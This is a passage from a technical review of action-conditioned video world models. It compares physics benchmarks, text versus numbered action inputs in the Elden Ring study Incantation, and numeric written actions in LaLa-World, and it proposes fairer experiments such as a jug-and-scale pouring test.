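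Training a policy on generated video can make it much worse if the video follows actions poorly. In one test, two rounds of training with Ctrl-World cut a policy's success rate from 59% to 14%. The researchers then added filters to discard videos that made no progress or did not match the commands. With these filters, a policy for emptying a bin improved from 52% to 65% with WorldSync and to 57% with Ctrl-World. On four tasks with real robots, the policies trained with WorldSync were 12 to 24 percentage points ahead, in 25 trials each. But this Ctrl-World had learned only from expert data, so we can't tell how much of WorldSync's lead came from its wider data and how much from its other two remedies.

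### Tests of physical correctness

A model can generate a video in which a robot's hand moves exactly as commanded but a dropped cup floats. Researchers usually test for such errors in physics separately, without giving the model any actions.

*How far is video generation from world model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) used simple synthetic scenes to study whether larger video models learn the laws of mechanics. The models predicted motion well under conditions like those in training, and scale also helped with new combinations of familiar elements. Outside the training range, however, the models failed and tended to imitate the nearest training example.

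*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduces Physics-IQ, a benchmark based on real footage. The researchers filmed 66 experiments, such as a ball hitting a rubber duck, from three angles and carried out each one twice. A model receives the opening of a video and a description, generates the next five seconds, and scores well if things move in the right place, at the right time and by the right amount. The second take shows how much the same experiment varies naturally. The early models, including Sora, did badly, and those with the most realistic pictures were not reliably better at physics.

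Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found faults in the benchmark itself. Of its 198 test videos, 69 had unclear descriptions and 59 contained stray movement that had nothing to do with the experiment. They corrected these and changed the scoring, so that 100 now means that a generated video is as close to the recording as the second take is. In the spring of 2026, six models scored as follows:

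| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 25.3 |

The low scores are not due only to bad physics. Sora 2 scored only 15.7 with the original descriptions, partly because it moved the camera when the camera should have stayed still. A version from October 2025 had scored 40.6 with the same descriptions, so the product got worse at this test within half a year. A physically possible video can also lose points because it differs from the one the researchers filmed.

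The highest score that Rädsch and colleagues report on the original benchmark is 62.6, which is not comparable with the scores above. It comes from a method that uses a latent world model to steer a video generator towards better physics. This gives some support to researchers who would rather predict features than pixels, although a video generator still produces the video.

MiraBench also checks physics, and its robot models do receive actions. It tracks moving objects and tests whether they accelerate, collide and bounce as they should. None of the 12 models scored above 25.5 out of 100. Kling 3.0 Omni scored 100 for keeping objects the same when something passed in front of them and 14.6 for their motion. Yang and colleagues don't report a score for real footage, so it is hard to say how bad 14.6 is.

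These results suggest that a model can produce video that looks right without having learned the world's rules. Zidan and colleagues conclude that video models capture regularities, such as that objects usually fall, without enforcing them as laws. They leave open whether passive video can ever be enough or whether a model also needs data from someone who intervenes. For action following, the evidence from WorldEcho and from Bateman and colleagues favours including such data. Physics-IQ provides no evidence on this question because the models it tests never receive an action that someone could change.

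### A test that would settle it

A decisive test would try several actions from the same starting state. A program would choose the actions at random, so that they carried no hidden information about the scene. Each action would run several times, because the same grasp can succeed once and then fail. The model would generate a set of videos for each action and be judged mainly on whether they were closer to the real outcomes of that action than to those of the other actions. A model that ignored the action would do no better than chance, however good its videos looked. The generated videos should also match the real failure rate, so if a real grasp failed three times in ten, the generated one should fail about as often.

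The score would have to cover the objects as well as the hands. To compare the views on what an action should be, researchers would also have to train the same base model on the same recordings, with the actions given in turn as keys, motor commands, latent actions and sentences. The sentences would describe what the robot attempts, not the outcome.

WorldEcho comes closest because it has different actions from the same state and a true outcome for each. It would still need repeated trials, other kinds of action and a score for objects. A simulator could easily supply most of the cases. But its physics is approximate, especially where a finger touches a cup, so a smaller set would have to come from a real robot, with someone putting the cup back in exactly the same place before every attempt.

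## Do written actions carry over to new actors and wordings?

*Incantation* (Zhu, Xing and colleagues, May 2026) compared written and numbered actions by training two versions of a video model on fights from *Elden Ring*, an action role-playing game. One version received each character's action as text, and the other received it as a number from a fixed list. The researchers then asked for moves that a character had never made in the training footage, and also tried wordings that were not in the training prompts.

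They argue that most action interfaces tie an action to whoever performs it. If only one boss performs the action labelled 12, a model can fit the data without learning the move separately from the boss. Keys control only the player, and a scene-level prompt may not make clear who should act. With a per-entity prompt, a user can direct any character and describe the move in words that also apply to others.

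### One sentence per character, four times a second

The prompt has a fixed template, "Player performs [action]. Boss performs [action]." The model gets a new prompt for every latent frame, which covers four video frames, or a quarter of a second. To control another character, the user adds another sentence. In one example, the model followed separate instructions for a player and two bosses, although each fight in its training data had only two characters.

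Incantation is based on the five-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2. For each new latent frame, it can use the first frame of the session and the latest seven, which cover 1.75 seconds. The prompt influences only the frame being generated. Suppose the boss has been standing still and the new prompt asks for a staff slam. If the finished frames could also attend to this text, the network would start to represent the last second as if the slam had already begun, and traces of the move could appear at the wrong time. The finished frames still influence the new one through self-attention, which keeps the movement smooth.

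The evidence for this restriction is thin. When past frames could attend to each other in both directions, as in the final design, the restriction made almost no difference to FVD (201.9 with it and 197.1 without, where lower is better). When each past frame could attend only to earlier ones, training collapsed without the restriction. But Zhu and colleagues report only FVD for these variants, so we can't tell whether the restriction improves action following.

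After distillation, the model generates 19.7 frames a second, and its picture quality held steady in sessions of almost two hours. But its memory is too short to keep count of hits, and no fighter died in ten-minute test fights. The researchers had to add a hit detector and a counter, which insert the written action for dying when a fighter should die.

The training data includes 30 hours of fights against a boss called Margit and 15 hours against another, the Crucible Knight. Software read the number of each character's current animation from the game's memory. A single heavy slash runs through about six or more animation numbers, so people who knew the game grouped the numbers into 13 player actions and 47 boss actions. Both versions of the model use the same groups. The numbered version accepts any of the 47 boss actions as input for either boss, so a missing input can't explain its failures.

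### Moves borrowed from another character

Each trial started from a picture that was not in the training data. The model first generated two seconds with both characters idle, so that no wind-up could reveal the next move, and then received the requested action for three seconds. Three people rated each clip without knowing which version had generated it. They marked the move as absent, partial or full, and a clip counted as a success if at least two of them marked it as partial or full.

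On five common moves by their usual characters, the text version succeeded in 95% of trials and the numbered version in 89%. Zhu and colleagues treat this as near parity, and so attribute any larger gap on borrowed moves to the way the action is expressed. But these rates count partial moves as successes. With only full moves counted, the averages are 79% and 57%, so the numbered version was already clearly weaker on familiar moves.

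The transfer test used five pairs of a move and a new character, with 20 trials each:

| Move and its usual owner | New character | Similar move the new character already had | Text, full (at least partial) | Number, full (at least partial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double light blade throw, Margit | Knight | None | 65% (80%) | 0% (15%) |
| Glowing tail sweep, Knight | Margit | Tail swipe without the glow | 20% (90%) | 0% (60%) |
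| Heavy overhead slash, Margit | Knight | Closely matching slash | 95% (100%) | 60% (75%) |
| Diagonal slash, Knight | Margit | Same name, much wider swing | 45% (95%) | 5% (25%) |
| Horizontal slash, Margit | Knight | Same name, different duration | 70% (80%) | 0% (40%) |
| Average | | | 59% (89%) | 13% (43%) |

With borrowed moves, the text version leads the numbered version by 46 percentage points on either way of counting. On the stricter count, it already led by 22 points with familiar moves, although the two tests use partly different moves. The numbered version's score fell by 44 points when the moves were borrowed, compared with 20 for the text version, so the text seems to help with transfer itself.

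Exactly one version succeeded in 52 matched trials, and in 49 of them it was the text version, so luck is very unlikely to explain the difference for these five pairs. Results for other pairs are much harder to predict. Only the blade throw was not related to any of the new character's own moves, so the best evidence for transferring a new action comes from 20 trials of one move. In three pairs, the new character already had a move with the same name, which makes the request closer to a rewording. This overlap also fits poorly with Zhu and colleagues' description of all five pairs as never encountered in training.

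The size of the text version's advantage depends a lot on who is judging. An AI judge that compared ten still frames from each clip preferred the text version 62% of the time and the numbered version 37%. It agreed with the human raters on the blade throw, choosing the text version in 85% of comparisons, but split evenly on the glowing tail, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to its lack of experience with the game. On the diagonal slash, the AI judge preferred text by only 55% to 45%, while the gap among human raters was 70 points.

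There is also no correct video to compare with, because the Knight never throws blades in *Elden Ring*. People could judge whether a clip looked like the named move, but not whether the blades flew at the right speed or did the right damage. The test measures how flexibly a user can direct the characters, which is useful for making new games, but a model in which the Knight couldn't throw blades would simulate *Elden Ring* more accurately.

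### Four new wordings

To test new wordings, Zhu and colleagues changed the names of four common moves by about one word each and ran ten trials per wording, with two raters.

| Training wording | New wording | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead slash | Downward slash | 100% |
| Tail of the crucible | Crucible tail | 100% |
| Shield block | Shield guard | 90% |
| Double light blade throw | Dual light blade throw | 70% |

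The average is 90%, against 0% for the numbered version, which had to score zero because its list of 47 numbers has no entry for new text. In practice, a developer could add a list of synonyms or a language model to match new wordings to the numbers, so that "downward slash" selects the number for the overhead slash. A fair comparison would have included such a matching step.

The researchers also tried two other wordings but left them out of the average. "Aerial slam", a rewording of "jump and mid-air slam", produced the wrong move in all ten trials. They excluded it because it could also describe other attacks from the air. They excluded "staff swing" because raters couldn't reliably tell the intended move from similar ones. Both reasons are reasonable, but users will type ambiguous phrases too. Counting "aerial slam" as a failure lowers the average to 72%.

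All four wordings refer to moves the model had already learned, so they show only that it tolerates some synonyms. An open vocabulary would also need to cover actions that aren't on the list. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the range of usable words depends on the pretrained text encoder, and that truly new terms would require training the encoder further.

Other recent work suggests that models don't always tolerate rewording. *LaLa-World* (2026) notes that action descriptions built from fixed templates expose a model to only a narrow range of language. Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026), in *Same Goal, Different Words*, ran 864 trials with three world-action models, which are robot policies that combine video prediction with choosing actions. An instruction can describe the same arrangement as the cup being left of the plate or the plate being right of the cup. When the instruction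 started from the object that was supposed to stay put, the rate of stable placements fell by 12.2 percentage points on average. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) similarly concludes that using video features to choose actions doesn't by itself make a robot policy robust to paraphrases. These results show that training on video doesn't guarantee a stable grasp of instructions. The same failures may not carry over directly to simulators, though, because a policy has to turn the sentence into movements, whereas a simulator has to draw the result.

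### The same recipe in another game

Zhu and colleagues also trained their model on about 83 hours of *The King of Fighters*, a two-dimensional fighting game. They kept the architecture and training settings and changed only the list of actions. The fast version followed the recorded actions in 94.0% of test clips, compared with 90.4% in *Elden Ring*. The method therefore works for a second, very different game, but the model had new training data for that game, so the result doesn't show that anything learned in *Elden Ring* helped.

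The result also doesn't show that fighting games need text. In *WanToFight*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a two-player model of *The King of Fighters '97* that takes eight keys per player and runs at 30 frames a second on a consumer graphics card. The network uses a reference picture of each character to identify which player's keys control it. The designers limited the model to basic moves, leaving out combos and characters' special attacks, for which names would be most useful. Zhu and colleagues themselves say that with a single character, text amounts to relabelling the buttons.

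### Why shared words could help

In the numbered version, each action i has its own vector wᵢ, which has no meaning at first. Training adjusts wᵢ only on clips that contain action i. If Margit is the only character who throws blades, a vector for "blades fly forward" and a vector for "Margit does this particular thing" predict those clips equally well, so the training loss doesn't favour the one that would also work for the Knight.

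In the text version, pretraining on captions has already connected words such as "throw" and "blade" to movements by many different bodies. Training on the *Elden Ring* clips only has to connect those words to the game's style. This also explains why the numbered version did best on the overhead slash, where the Knight's own move was close enough to pass for Margit's.

If this explanation is right, the advantage comes from meanings learned in pretraining, and it shouldn't matter whether a user types anything. A developer could keep the numbered list but take each number's vector from the text encoder, much as He, Zhang and colleagues replaced key numbers with short phrases. Zhu and colleagues consider this a restricted form of text control and expect it to recover most of the gap for moves with a relative, provided the vectors are frozen. They say the benefit is lost if training can change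 the vectors, but they give no numbers for either version. This is the most important comparison missing from the paper, because it would show whether users need free text or whether a fixed list with better vectors is enough.

Results from a larger model give the explanation some support. In *H3-World* (September 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on Incantation, trained MiniMax H3 on about 8,000 game clips to take a short instruction for each latent frame. Even before this training, H3 turned the camera in the right direction when one instruction applied to the whole clip, about as strongly as the adapted model did. But when the instruction switched from left to right halfway through, the original H3 barely responded, while the adapted model followed both parts. H3 could already turn the words into the right camera movements, and the training taught it when to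 make them.

Chen and colleagues also compared text with two kinds of learned action vector, and only text produced clear, coordinated movement. This is consistent with Incantation's results, but they show it for a single held-out clip. Their test of new combinations is similarly small. The model can combine nine character instructions with 16 camera instructions, giving 135 valid pairs, 83 of which appear in training. The researchers show one missing pair working in two scenes and say that a more systematic evaluation is needed.

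### When transfer should fail

If transfer depends on related examples, it should get worse as those examples become scarcer. In *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied this with a model that learned words from scratch, using pictures from before and after an action. The model described an action from the two pictures, and they measured its surprisal, which is higher when the model gives the correct word a lower probability. In one setup, surprisal averaged 4.44 bits for familiar verb-object pairs and 6.52 bits for new pairs made from familiar words, so the probability of the correct word was about four times lower for the new pairs.

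The verb was only slightly harder to predict in a new pair (7.89 bits against 7.30), while the object was much harder (5.16 against 1.58). One likely reason is that the model predicts the object after the verb, so it gives higher probability to objects that usually go with that verb. The two tests also used different words, which may explain part of the gap. Ma and colleagues found that learning to predict the pictures helped most with verbs defined by a result, such as "open" or "fill", and less with verbs defined by a manner of moving. Before-and-after pictures contain little information about manner. A video model has the frames in between, but it still needs enough examples of the movement.

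Whether an action carries over also depends on the new character's body. Margit and the Knight can both swing weapons, and both already have some kind of tail attack. A snake told to throw two blades is a harder case because it has no hands. A simulator should show the attempt failing, but a generator that follows the text closely might give the snake arms. That output would count as a success in Incantation's test if the throw looked right. None of the test's five pairs checks whether the model handles an impossible action correctly.

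### Text may not identify the actor

A model can apply a clearly written action to the wrong character. *ActionParty* (Pondaven, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 46 simple two-dimensional games with up to seven players, some of whom look identical. A model controlled only by text moved the players correctly 15.8% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the paper's own model, which has a separate token for each player and tracks that player's position. The text-only model was more accurate on the first move than on later ones, because it lost track of the players as they left their starting positions.

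In the same study, restricting each player's token to the action for its own frame cut movement accuracy in a two-player game from 87.2% to 5.2%. Incantation applies its restriction to the video rather than to player tokens, so the results don't contradict each other. But they suggest that limiting an action to a single moment isn't always a good idea.

*Elden Ring* is a much easier case, because the player and the boss look different and keep the same roles throughout. The later *ReactiveGWM* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with Incantation, kept written commands but added a marker for each character's location in the first frame. In a game with up to six characters, the model made the selected character jump while the others stayed idle in 95% to 100% of cases, depending on the AI judge. Without the marker, the rate fell to 15%, though picture quality hardly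 changed. Prompts for individual characters therefore need a reliable way to link each name in the text to a character on the screen.

Moves can also carry over to characters with a new look when the actions aren't written in words. *Fight World Model* (Li, John and colleagues, 2026) uses a game engine to work out the fight and draw the actions, hits and health as coloured marks for the video model. A reference picture sets each fighter's appearance, so users can change it without retraining the model. When the researchers replaced the marks for actions and hits with text, but still drew the fighters' positions, a joint score for actions, reactions and health fell from 98.5 to 76.4. Pictures can thus work better than words when a fighter only changes costume, which is easier than giving its move to a different kind of body.

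### How to test transfer more fairly

No independent group appears to have repeated Incantation's comparison. Zhu and colleagues have released a preview of the *Elden Ring* clips and plan to release the rest with the full project. Repeating the five pairs would be useful, but a better test would start by pairing every character with every move. With ten characters and 20 moves, researchers could choose 60 of the 200 pairs at random before training and leave them out of the data.

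An open-source game such as *Hikou no Mizu*, which Wang and colleagues used for ReactiveGWM, would be a good choice. Its code can be changed to let any character attempt any move, so every missing pair of character and move could have a true recording. Some moves should be impossible for some characters, and the recordings should show what happens when those characters try them. Several characters should also look alike, to check whether the model picks the right one.

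The same video model would then train with four kinds of input: ordinary numbers, numbers with fixed vectors from the text encoder, normal text, and text in which a made-up word replaces each move's name. If the fixed vectors did as well as normal text and the made-up words did as badly as ordinary numbers, text's advantage would come from meanings the encoder learned in pretraining. For the test of new wordings, people who had not seen any results would write the phrases, and all their phrases would be scored. For the numbered versions, a language model would match each phrase to the closest action on the list.

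## Can words be precise enough, and what would a text vocabulary need?

In *Elden Ring*, the name of a move is enough to specify the action, because the game fixes how far a sword swings. Most physical actions also involve amounts. To pour tea, a robot has to tilt the pot by some angle for some time, and the instruction "pour the tea" specifies neither.

### One instruction, many motions

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STORM*, a paper on robot planning, object to written actions because similar instructions can accompany very different motions in the training data, which gives text poor control over a video model. They argue that numerical actions are an unambiguous signal. According to *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, language is often too coarse for fine control, and a model that takes text often needs another component to turn its predictions into movements or check that they are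 possible. *MechVerse* (2026), a benchmark of mechanical motion, gives the example of the prompt "a box opening", which a model can satisfy with a motion that looks plausible but that the box's parts would not allow.

The objection can be written as a formula. Let m be the exact movement, and suppose the text affects the video only through m. A model that receives the text then predicts:

p(video | past, text) = Σₘ p(video | past, m) · p(m | past, text)

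The last factor is how often each movement appears with that text in the training data. If people tilted the pot gently in half of the clips labelled "pour the tea" and steeply in the other half, even a perfect model would show each version half the time. A larger network wouldn't help, because the user never specified how steeply to tilt the pot.

This is a strong argument against instructions like "pour the tea", but a weaker one against language in general, because a sentence can be more precise. "Tilt the pot by 50 degrees and hold it for five seconds" fits far fewer movements.

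STORM's experiments don't settle whether words can be precise enough, because its video model receives both the instruction and the numbers, and Lin and colleagues never test either alone. Their system predicts the outcomes of several candidate movements and searches for the best. This raised average success on four simulated tasks from 47.9% to 51.0%, or about three more successes in 96 trials. In block stacking, success stayed at 12.5%, so precise input evidently doesn't guarantee a precise prediction. Lin and colleagues attribute this result to the difficulty of predicting contact.

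### Writing the numbers into the sentence

The best reply so far comes from *LaLa-World*, an October 2026 paper by researchers at NAVER AI Lab and several universities. It keeps the numbers by using a program to turn each recorded action into a phrase such as "move 2 left and 4 up" or "push with force 2 downward". The words also remove an ambiguity in bare vectors, since [2, 4] might be a distance in one dataset and a force in another.

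Like V-JEPA 2-AC, LaLa-World predicts features instead of generating video. A frozen image encoder turns frames into features, and a small language model, Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, uses these features and the written action to predict the features of the next frame. The training data contains about 5.2 million transitions from seven simulated and real control datasets, and another 1.4 million from captioned videos and edited images, where the text describes what changed.

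To plan, a program samples hundreds of numerical action sequences and converts them to text. LaLa-World predicts where each sequence leads, and the program keeps those whose predicted outcomes are closest to a picture of the goal. The table gives success rates in percent. The rival models take number vectors, and their developers' methods require a separate model for each kind of task. In the last column, LaLa-World received only rough words for the amounts.

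| Task | Best rival | LaLa-World, numbers in text | LaLa-World, rough words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a dot through a gap in a wall | 90.6 | 95.8 | 83.3 |
| Push a ball through a maze | 60.4 | 56.2 | 47.9 |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 68.8 | 81.2 | 4.2 |
| Reach a point with a robot arm | 66.7 | 75.0 | 70.8 |
| Reach a point behind a wall | 47.9 | 52.1 | 60.4 |
| Reach an object in a new simulated kitchen | 37.5 | 40.6 | 28.1 |
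| Place an object in that kitchen | 34.4 | 46.9 | 25.0 |

LaLa-World was also ahead at arranging rope and loose material, though these tests had only 24 and 12 trials, respectively. In a test that compared planned movements with those recorded from a real arm, it scored 40.2 and the best rival scored 43.0.

These results don't isolate the effect of writing numbers as text, because LaLa-World also learned from much more varied data. In a closer comparison, LaLa-World predictors trained separately for each domain averaged 54.5 over six tasks, against 53.4 for JEPA-WMs, the strongest family of number-vector models. Training one LaLa-World predictor on all the data raised the average to 60.2. Writing the numbers as text therefore seems to lower scores little or not at all, and the gain seems to come mainly from combining data that separate number formats keep apart. This isn't a clean test, because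 the two kinds of model also differ in other ways.

### What rough words cost

For the last column of the table, a program divided the range of each movement into three equal parts. It described movements in the lowest third with "slightly", those in the middle third with no modifier, and those in the highest third with "far". If the largest recorded movement to the left was 6, then 0.4 became "move slightly left" and 4.5 became "move far left". The planner still sampled exact numbers and the simulator still executed them, but the world model received only the vaguer phrases.

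Success at pushing the T-shaped block fell from 81.2% to 4.2%. The block has to end up close to its target position and within 20 degrees of its target angle, so small differences in a push matter. On most other tasks, success fell much less, and the apparent gain at reaching behind a wall is within the margin of error. Unfamiliar wording can't explain the drop, because the training data paired each simulated movement with both kinds of description. The drop is the most direct evidence for the precision objection, but it also shows the objection's limit, because the same model succeeded when the sentence contained a number.

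LaLa-World's sentences still omit some detail. In most of the simulated tasks, one prediction covers five smaller commands, and the text gives only their sum. This reduces five two-number commands from ten numbers to two, but moving 2 to the left and then 2 to the right adds up to no movement, even if the hand knocked over a cup on the way.

Robot policies offer further evidence that text can carry numbers, though they write actions rather than read them. *VLA-0* (2025) reports state-of-the-art results for a policy that writes its commands as ordinary strings of digits. *Actions as Language* (2025) uses phrases such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters". With lightweight fine-tuning, such phrases worked better than the common practice of assigning actions to tokens that the language model rarely uses. In *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026), every quantity has a plus or minus sign and two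 decimal places. A grammar blocks malformed commands as the model writes them, but the model can still write the wrong number.

### Does the model read the words?

LaLa-World tested rewording by changing the templates after training while keeping the numbers and directions the same. For example, "move the gripper" became "shift the robot hand". The average score over five domains fell from 59.3 to 52.5 for a model trained only on control data, but only from 61.6 to 61.0 for one that had also learned from captioned videos and image edits. Varied language in training clearly helps, but this is an easy kind of rewording. LaLa-World didn't test phrases like "twice as far as last time" or "until it touches the edge".

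They also checked whether the model responds to the meaning of a direction. Their score compares the error of a prediction with the error of assuming that nothing changes:

S = 1 − ‖predicted next features − true next features‖ / ‖current features − true next features‖

A perfect prediction scores 1 and a prediction of no change scores 0. If someone swaps "left" and "right" in the text but keeps the original outcome as the target, a model that follows the words should score below 0. The standard version roughly did so. A version built on another language model, Nemotron, had almost the same prediction error in validation, but its score hardly changed when the directions were reversed. It had learned to predict well without relying on the direction words, so a low prediction error isn't evidence that a model follows text.

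The paper also compares LaLa-World with RAEv2, an image generator that the researchers adapted to predict the next frame. Both models used the same image encoder, training data and written actions. After up to 12 hours of training, LaLa-World reached an average planning score of 59.4, while RAEv2 reached 48.0 with five denoising steps per prediction and 40.4 with one. LaLa-World also planned 13.9 times faster than the five-step version.

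During planning, both models predict features and neither needs to generate an image, although the researchers present this as a comparison between predicting features and generating pixels. The main difference is that RAEv2 predicts features by removing noise. It also started from weights for generating images and received its text through a separate frozen encoder, so part of LaLa-World's lead may come from using a language model as its predictor. The result supports feature prediction for planning, but it isn't evidence about text versus numbers, because both models took text.

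Written actions have a practical advantage over vectors because a general language model can propose them. When Claude Opus 5 replaced the sampling program, it wrote candidate plans as text and revised them after seeing how close each came to the goal. It solved every case of the wall task with 90 predicted sequences per attempt, while the sampler solved 95.8% with 9,000. In the ball maze, it solved only 31.2% of cases, compared with 56.2% for the sampler.

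### Half a cup of tea

Suppose Mira and Tom are sitting at a kitchen table with a teapot and an empty 200-millilitre cup. The user wants Mira to pour half a cup with her left hand. If the tea flows at 20 millilitres a second, this takes five seconds.

With keys, a designer has to add a key for pouring and collect footage of pouring. The player then holds the key down until the cup looks half full. If the picture lags by 112 milliseconds, as in Matrix-Game 4.0, about 2 extra millilitres will flow. A yes-or-no key can therefore control an amount quite precisely, as long as someone can watch and react. But the player can't choose the hand or the angle of the pot without more keys, and can't make Tom pour unless Tom is the player's character.

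Motor commands for the left arm might consist of seven numbers, 15 times a second. Nine seconds of reaching, pouring and returning would take 945 numbers. These specify how the hand moves and the pot tilts at every moment, but none of them stands for "half a cup". The amount poured also depends on how full the pot is, so the model has to predict it. An engineer testing a robot wants that prediction. A user directing a scene would have to find the right tilt by trial and error, and the model would still determine Tom's behaviour.

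To use latent actions, the user needs a video of someone pouring half a cup with the left hand. An encoder extracts action codes from the video, and the video model applies them to Mira. If the codes depend on position in the picture and Mira faces the other way, her right hand may move instead. The codes may also include the rising tea, which would give the model the outcome along with the action. The user might need another video for a third of a cup.

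A scene-level prompt such as "Someone pours half a cup of tea with the left hand" doesn't specify who pours, when they start or how fast they tilt the pot. It also includes a result, "half a cup", so a model that follows the text closely may draw a half-full cup even if the pot is nearly empty.

Timed text for each person, with numbers, can specify much more:

| Seconds | Addressed to | Action |
|---|---|---|
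| 0–2 | Mira | Grips the teapot with her left hand, lifts it 15 cm and holds the spout over the cup |
| 2–3 | Mira | Tilts the pot forward by 50 degrees |
| 3–8 | Mira | Holds the pot at that angle |
| 8–9 | Mira | Turns the pot upright |
| 0–9 | Mira | Talks to Tom |
| 5–6 | Tom | Pulls the cup 10 cm towards himself |

This prompt describes what Mira attempts, so the model still has to predict how much tea comes out. It also has to predict that the tea lands on the table after Tom moves the cup, since the prompt doesn't say so. The prompt doesn't specify how hard she grips or the exact path of her hand. If it used LaLa-World's rough words instead of degrees, and the largest recorded tilt were 90 degrees, tilts of 32 and 58 degrees would share one description, even though the larger tilt might pour out far more tea.

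Most users would probably type "Mira pours half a cup" and let a language model fill in the rest of the script. The model would have to guess the 50 degrees, and a good simulator would show if the guess was wrong.

### Requirements for a text vocabulary

The example suggests eight requirements, and current systems meet them unevenly.

| Requirement | In the tea example | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Open wording | "Pour", "serve" and "fill halfway" all work | Partly met; models accept any sentence, but the tests cover few rewordings and some fail |
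| Addressing | Mira pours and Tom doesn't | Works for a few distinct characters; lookalikes need a marker for their position |
| Start and end times | The pouring stops after five seconds | Formats exist; nobody has reported how accurately models keep to them |
| Magnitude | The pot tilts by 50 degrees | Works for predicting features in simple tasks; video models mostly have rough levels |
| Overlapping actions | Mira talks while pouring | Formats exist; the evidence is mostly examples |
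| Agent's action or world event | Mira can lift the pot but can't declare it full | Formats can separate the two, but a model may not enforce the limit |
| Defined result for impossible actions | An empty pot pours nothing | Met only where someone has written a rule |
| Labels that tie words to motion | "50 degrees" goes with a measured 50 degrees | Available from games, simulators and robots; rare for ordinary video |

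Runway's WorldPrompt has places for addresses, times and overlapping actions, but providing a format doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. MiniMax H3, for example, followed timed instructions only after Chen and colleagues trained it on them. Fast pans then moved the view visibly further than slow ones, so the model had learned something about magnitude, but users could choose only between these two speeds and couldn't ask for a pan of 30 degrees.

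*H3-World* also shows why overlapping actions are hard to learn. Nearly all the upward and downward camera movements in its training data happen while the character is standing still. A model can accept "walks forward" and "camera tilts up" together even if it was trained on almost no recordings of both happening at once. A program that combined actions at random could fill this gap, much as GameFactory's balanced play did for single keys.

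One way to handle impossible actions is to have an engine determine the result and use the video model only to draw it, as in *Programmable World Model* (2026). The engine could have a rule that an empty pot pours nothing, but somebody has to write a rule for every such case. The alternative is to train the video model on recordings of failed attempts, with text that describes only the attempt.

Most of the other requirements depend on good labels. *MechVerse* shows how much a careful label might contain. Its prompts identify the parts by colour, state which ones move, and give the type, direction and speed (slow, medium or fast) of the motion. Ordinary video can reveal much of this, but not force. Robot logs are more exact if they record the right thing, but a robot's recorded path can contain part of the outcome. *LaLa-World*'s labels for real robot data can also contain part of the outcome,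 because it derives the text from how far the hand actually moved between frames.

### Combining text with a continuous channel

Text doesn't have to specify everything, because it can be combined with other kinds of control. *WorldRoamBench* sorts current interactive models by whether they take keys, camera paths or language, and describes these types of control as overlapping. Several models already use text for events and numbers for the camera. The obvious next step is to extend this combination to hands and objects.

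Zhu and colleagues put precise camera paths, forces and speeds outside the scope of Incantation's text interface. They propose, but have not built, a parallel module for continuous numbers. Text would still describe what each character does, and the module would feed into the same layers of the network for each latent frame. In the tea example, the text would be "Mira pours with her left hand" and the module would supply the angle of the pot.

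Xue and colleagues offer one way to represent the continuous part. UniAction represents a force as two points in the picture, the tail and head of an arrow, and the offset between them gives the force's direction and strength. *In-Video Instructions* (2025) is simpler for a user, who draws an arrow on the object in the starting image. The arrow indicates direction and distance, which text often conveys poorly. The paper finds ordinary prompts good enough for camera movement. But an arrow on a flat picture may not make clear whether the teapot moves towards the camera or away from it.

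Other systems convert the text into a more exact form before generating video. *Towards a Generalizable Bimanual Foundation Policy via Flow-based Video Prediction* (Fan, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to convert an instruction into optical flow and another to convert the flow into video. This gives the second model a clear motion to follow, but the first still has to pick one of the many motions that fit the instruction. *Neural Rendering Compiler* (2026) converts a prompt into a crude animated 3D scene, measured in metres, for the video model to paint over. Its instructions require the exact number of jumps or claps stated, and rotations that reach the stated angle. This would suit the 50-degree tilt, since code can rotate a teapot by an exact angle. The tea is harder to represent because the scene consists of boxes, spheres and similar shapes.

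Two channels can also conflict. If the text says that Mira pours with her left hand and the numbers move her right, the designer has to decide which one wins. A less visible problem is that the text can teach the model to ignore the numbers. As with expert demonstrations, a predictable command adds little to a prediction, and on average extra text never makes the command less predictable:

H(command | past, text) ≤ H(command | past)

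If every clip labelled "fills half the cup" shows a half-full cup, the model can predict the ending from the label and gains little from learning what the tilt does. Such a model would look accurate on ordinary recordings but fail when a user combined the same text with a smaller tilt. To prevent this, the text should describe the attempted action rather than its outcome, and training should pair the same sentence with many different commands. Randomly leaving out the text during training would also force the model to learn from the numerical commands.

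### An experiment with a jug and a scale

Pouring would make a good test of whether a hybrid is enough, because a scale can measure the result. A robot arm would pour water from a transparent jug into a straight-sided glass. A program would randomly choose the tilt, the pouring time and the jug's fill level, leave the jug empty in some trials, and repeat each setting several times. The researchers would record the commanded movement and the weight of the water.

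They would then train the same video model four times on the same recordings, each time with a different input: words without numbers, words with numbers, motor commands, or words and motor commands together. They would estimate the predicted volume from the level in the generated glass and compare it with the scale reading. Held-out trials would cover new angles, new wordings and containers that appeared in training only with other actions.

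The hybrid would also need to have each channel tested separately. Changing the commanded tilt while keeping the sentence fixed should change the amount of water as it does in reality. Replacing "pours slowly" with an equivalent phrase should change nothing if the commands stay the same. A hybrid would be good enough for this task if its volume error matched that of the model with motor commands and it handled new words and containers as well as the text models did.

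If words with numbers also matched the motor commands, pouring wouldn't need the second channel. The next comparison could use stirring or shaking, where the hand reverses direction several times a second and a sentence that gives only the total movement would leave out most of the action.

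## Do results in generated worlds hold outside them?

People mostly use simulators to make decisions, such as which of two robot policies to deploy. A practical test of a video model is therefore whether policies ranked or trained inside it, and plans made with it, perform as predicted in the real environment.

### Why the three uses tolerate different errors

Suppose a policy's success rate in the video model equals its real rate plus some bias. For two policies, A and B:

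simulated A − simulated B = (real A − real B) + (bias A − bias B)

If the model makes every policy look 20 points worse than it is, the ranking is still right. Two policies swap places only if the model's errors favour the weaker one by more than the real gap between them.

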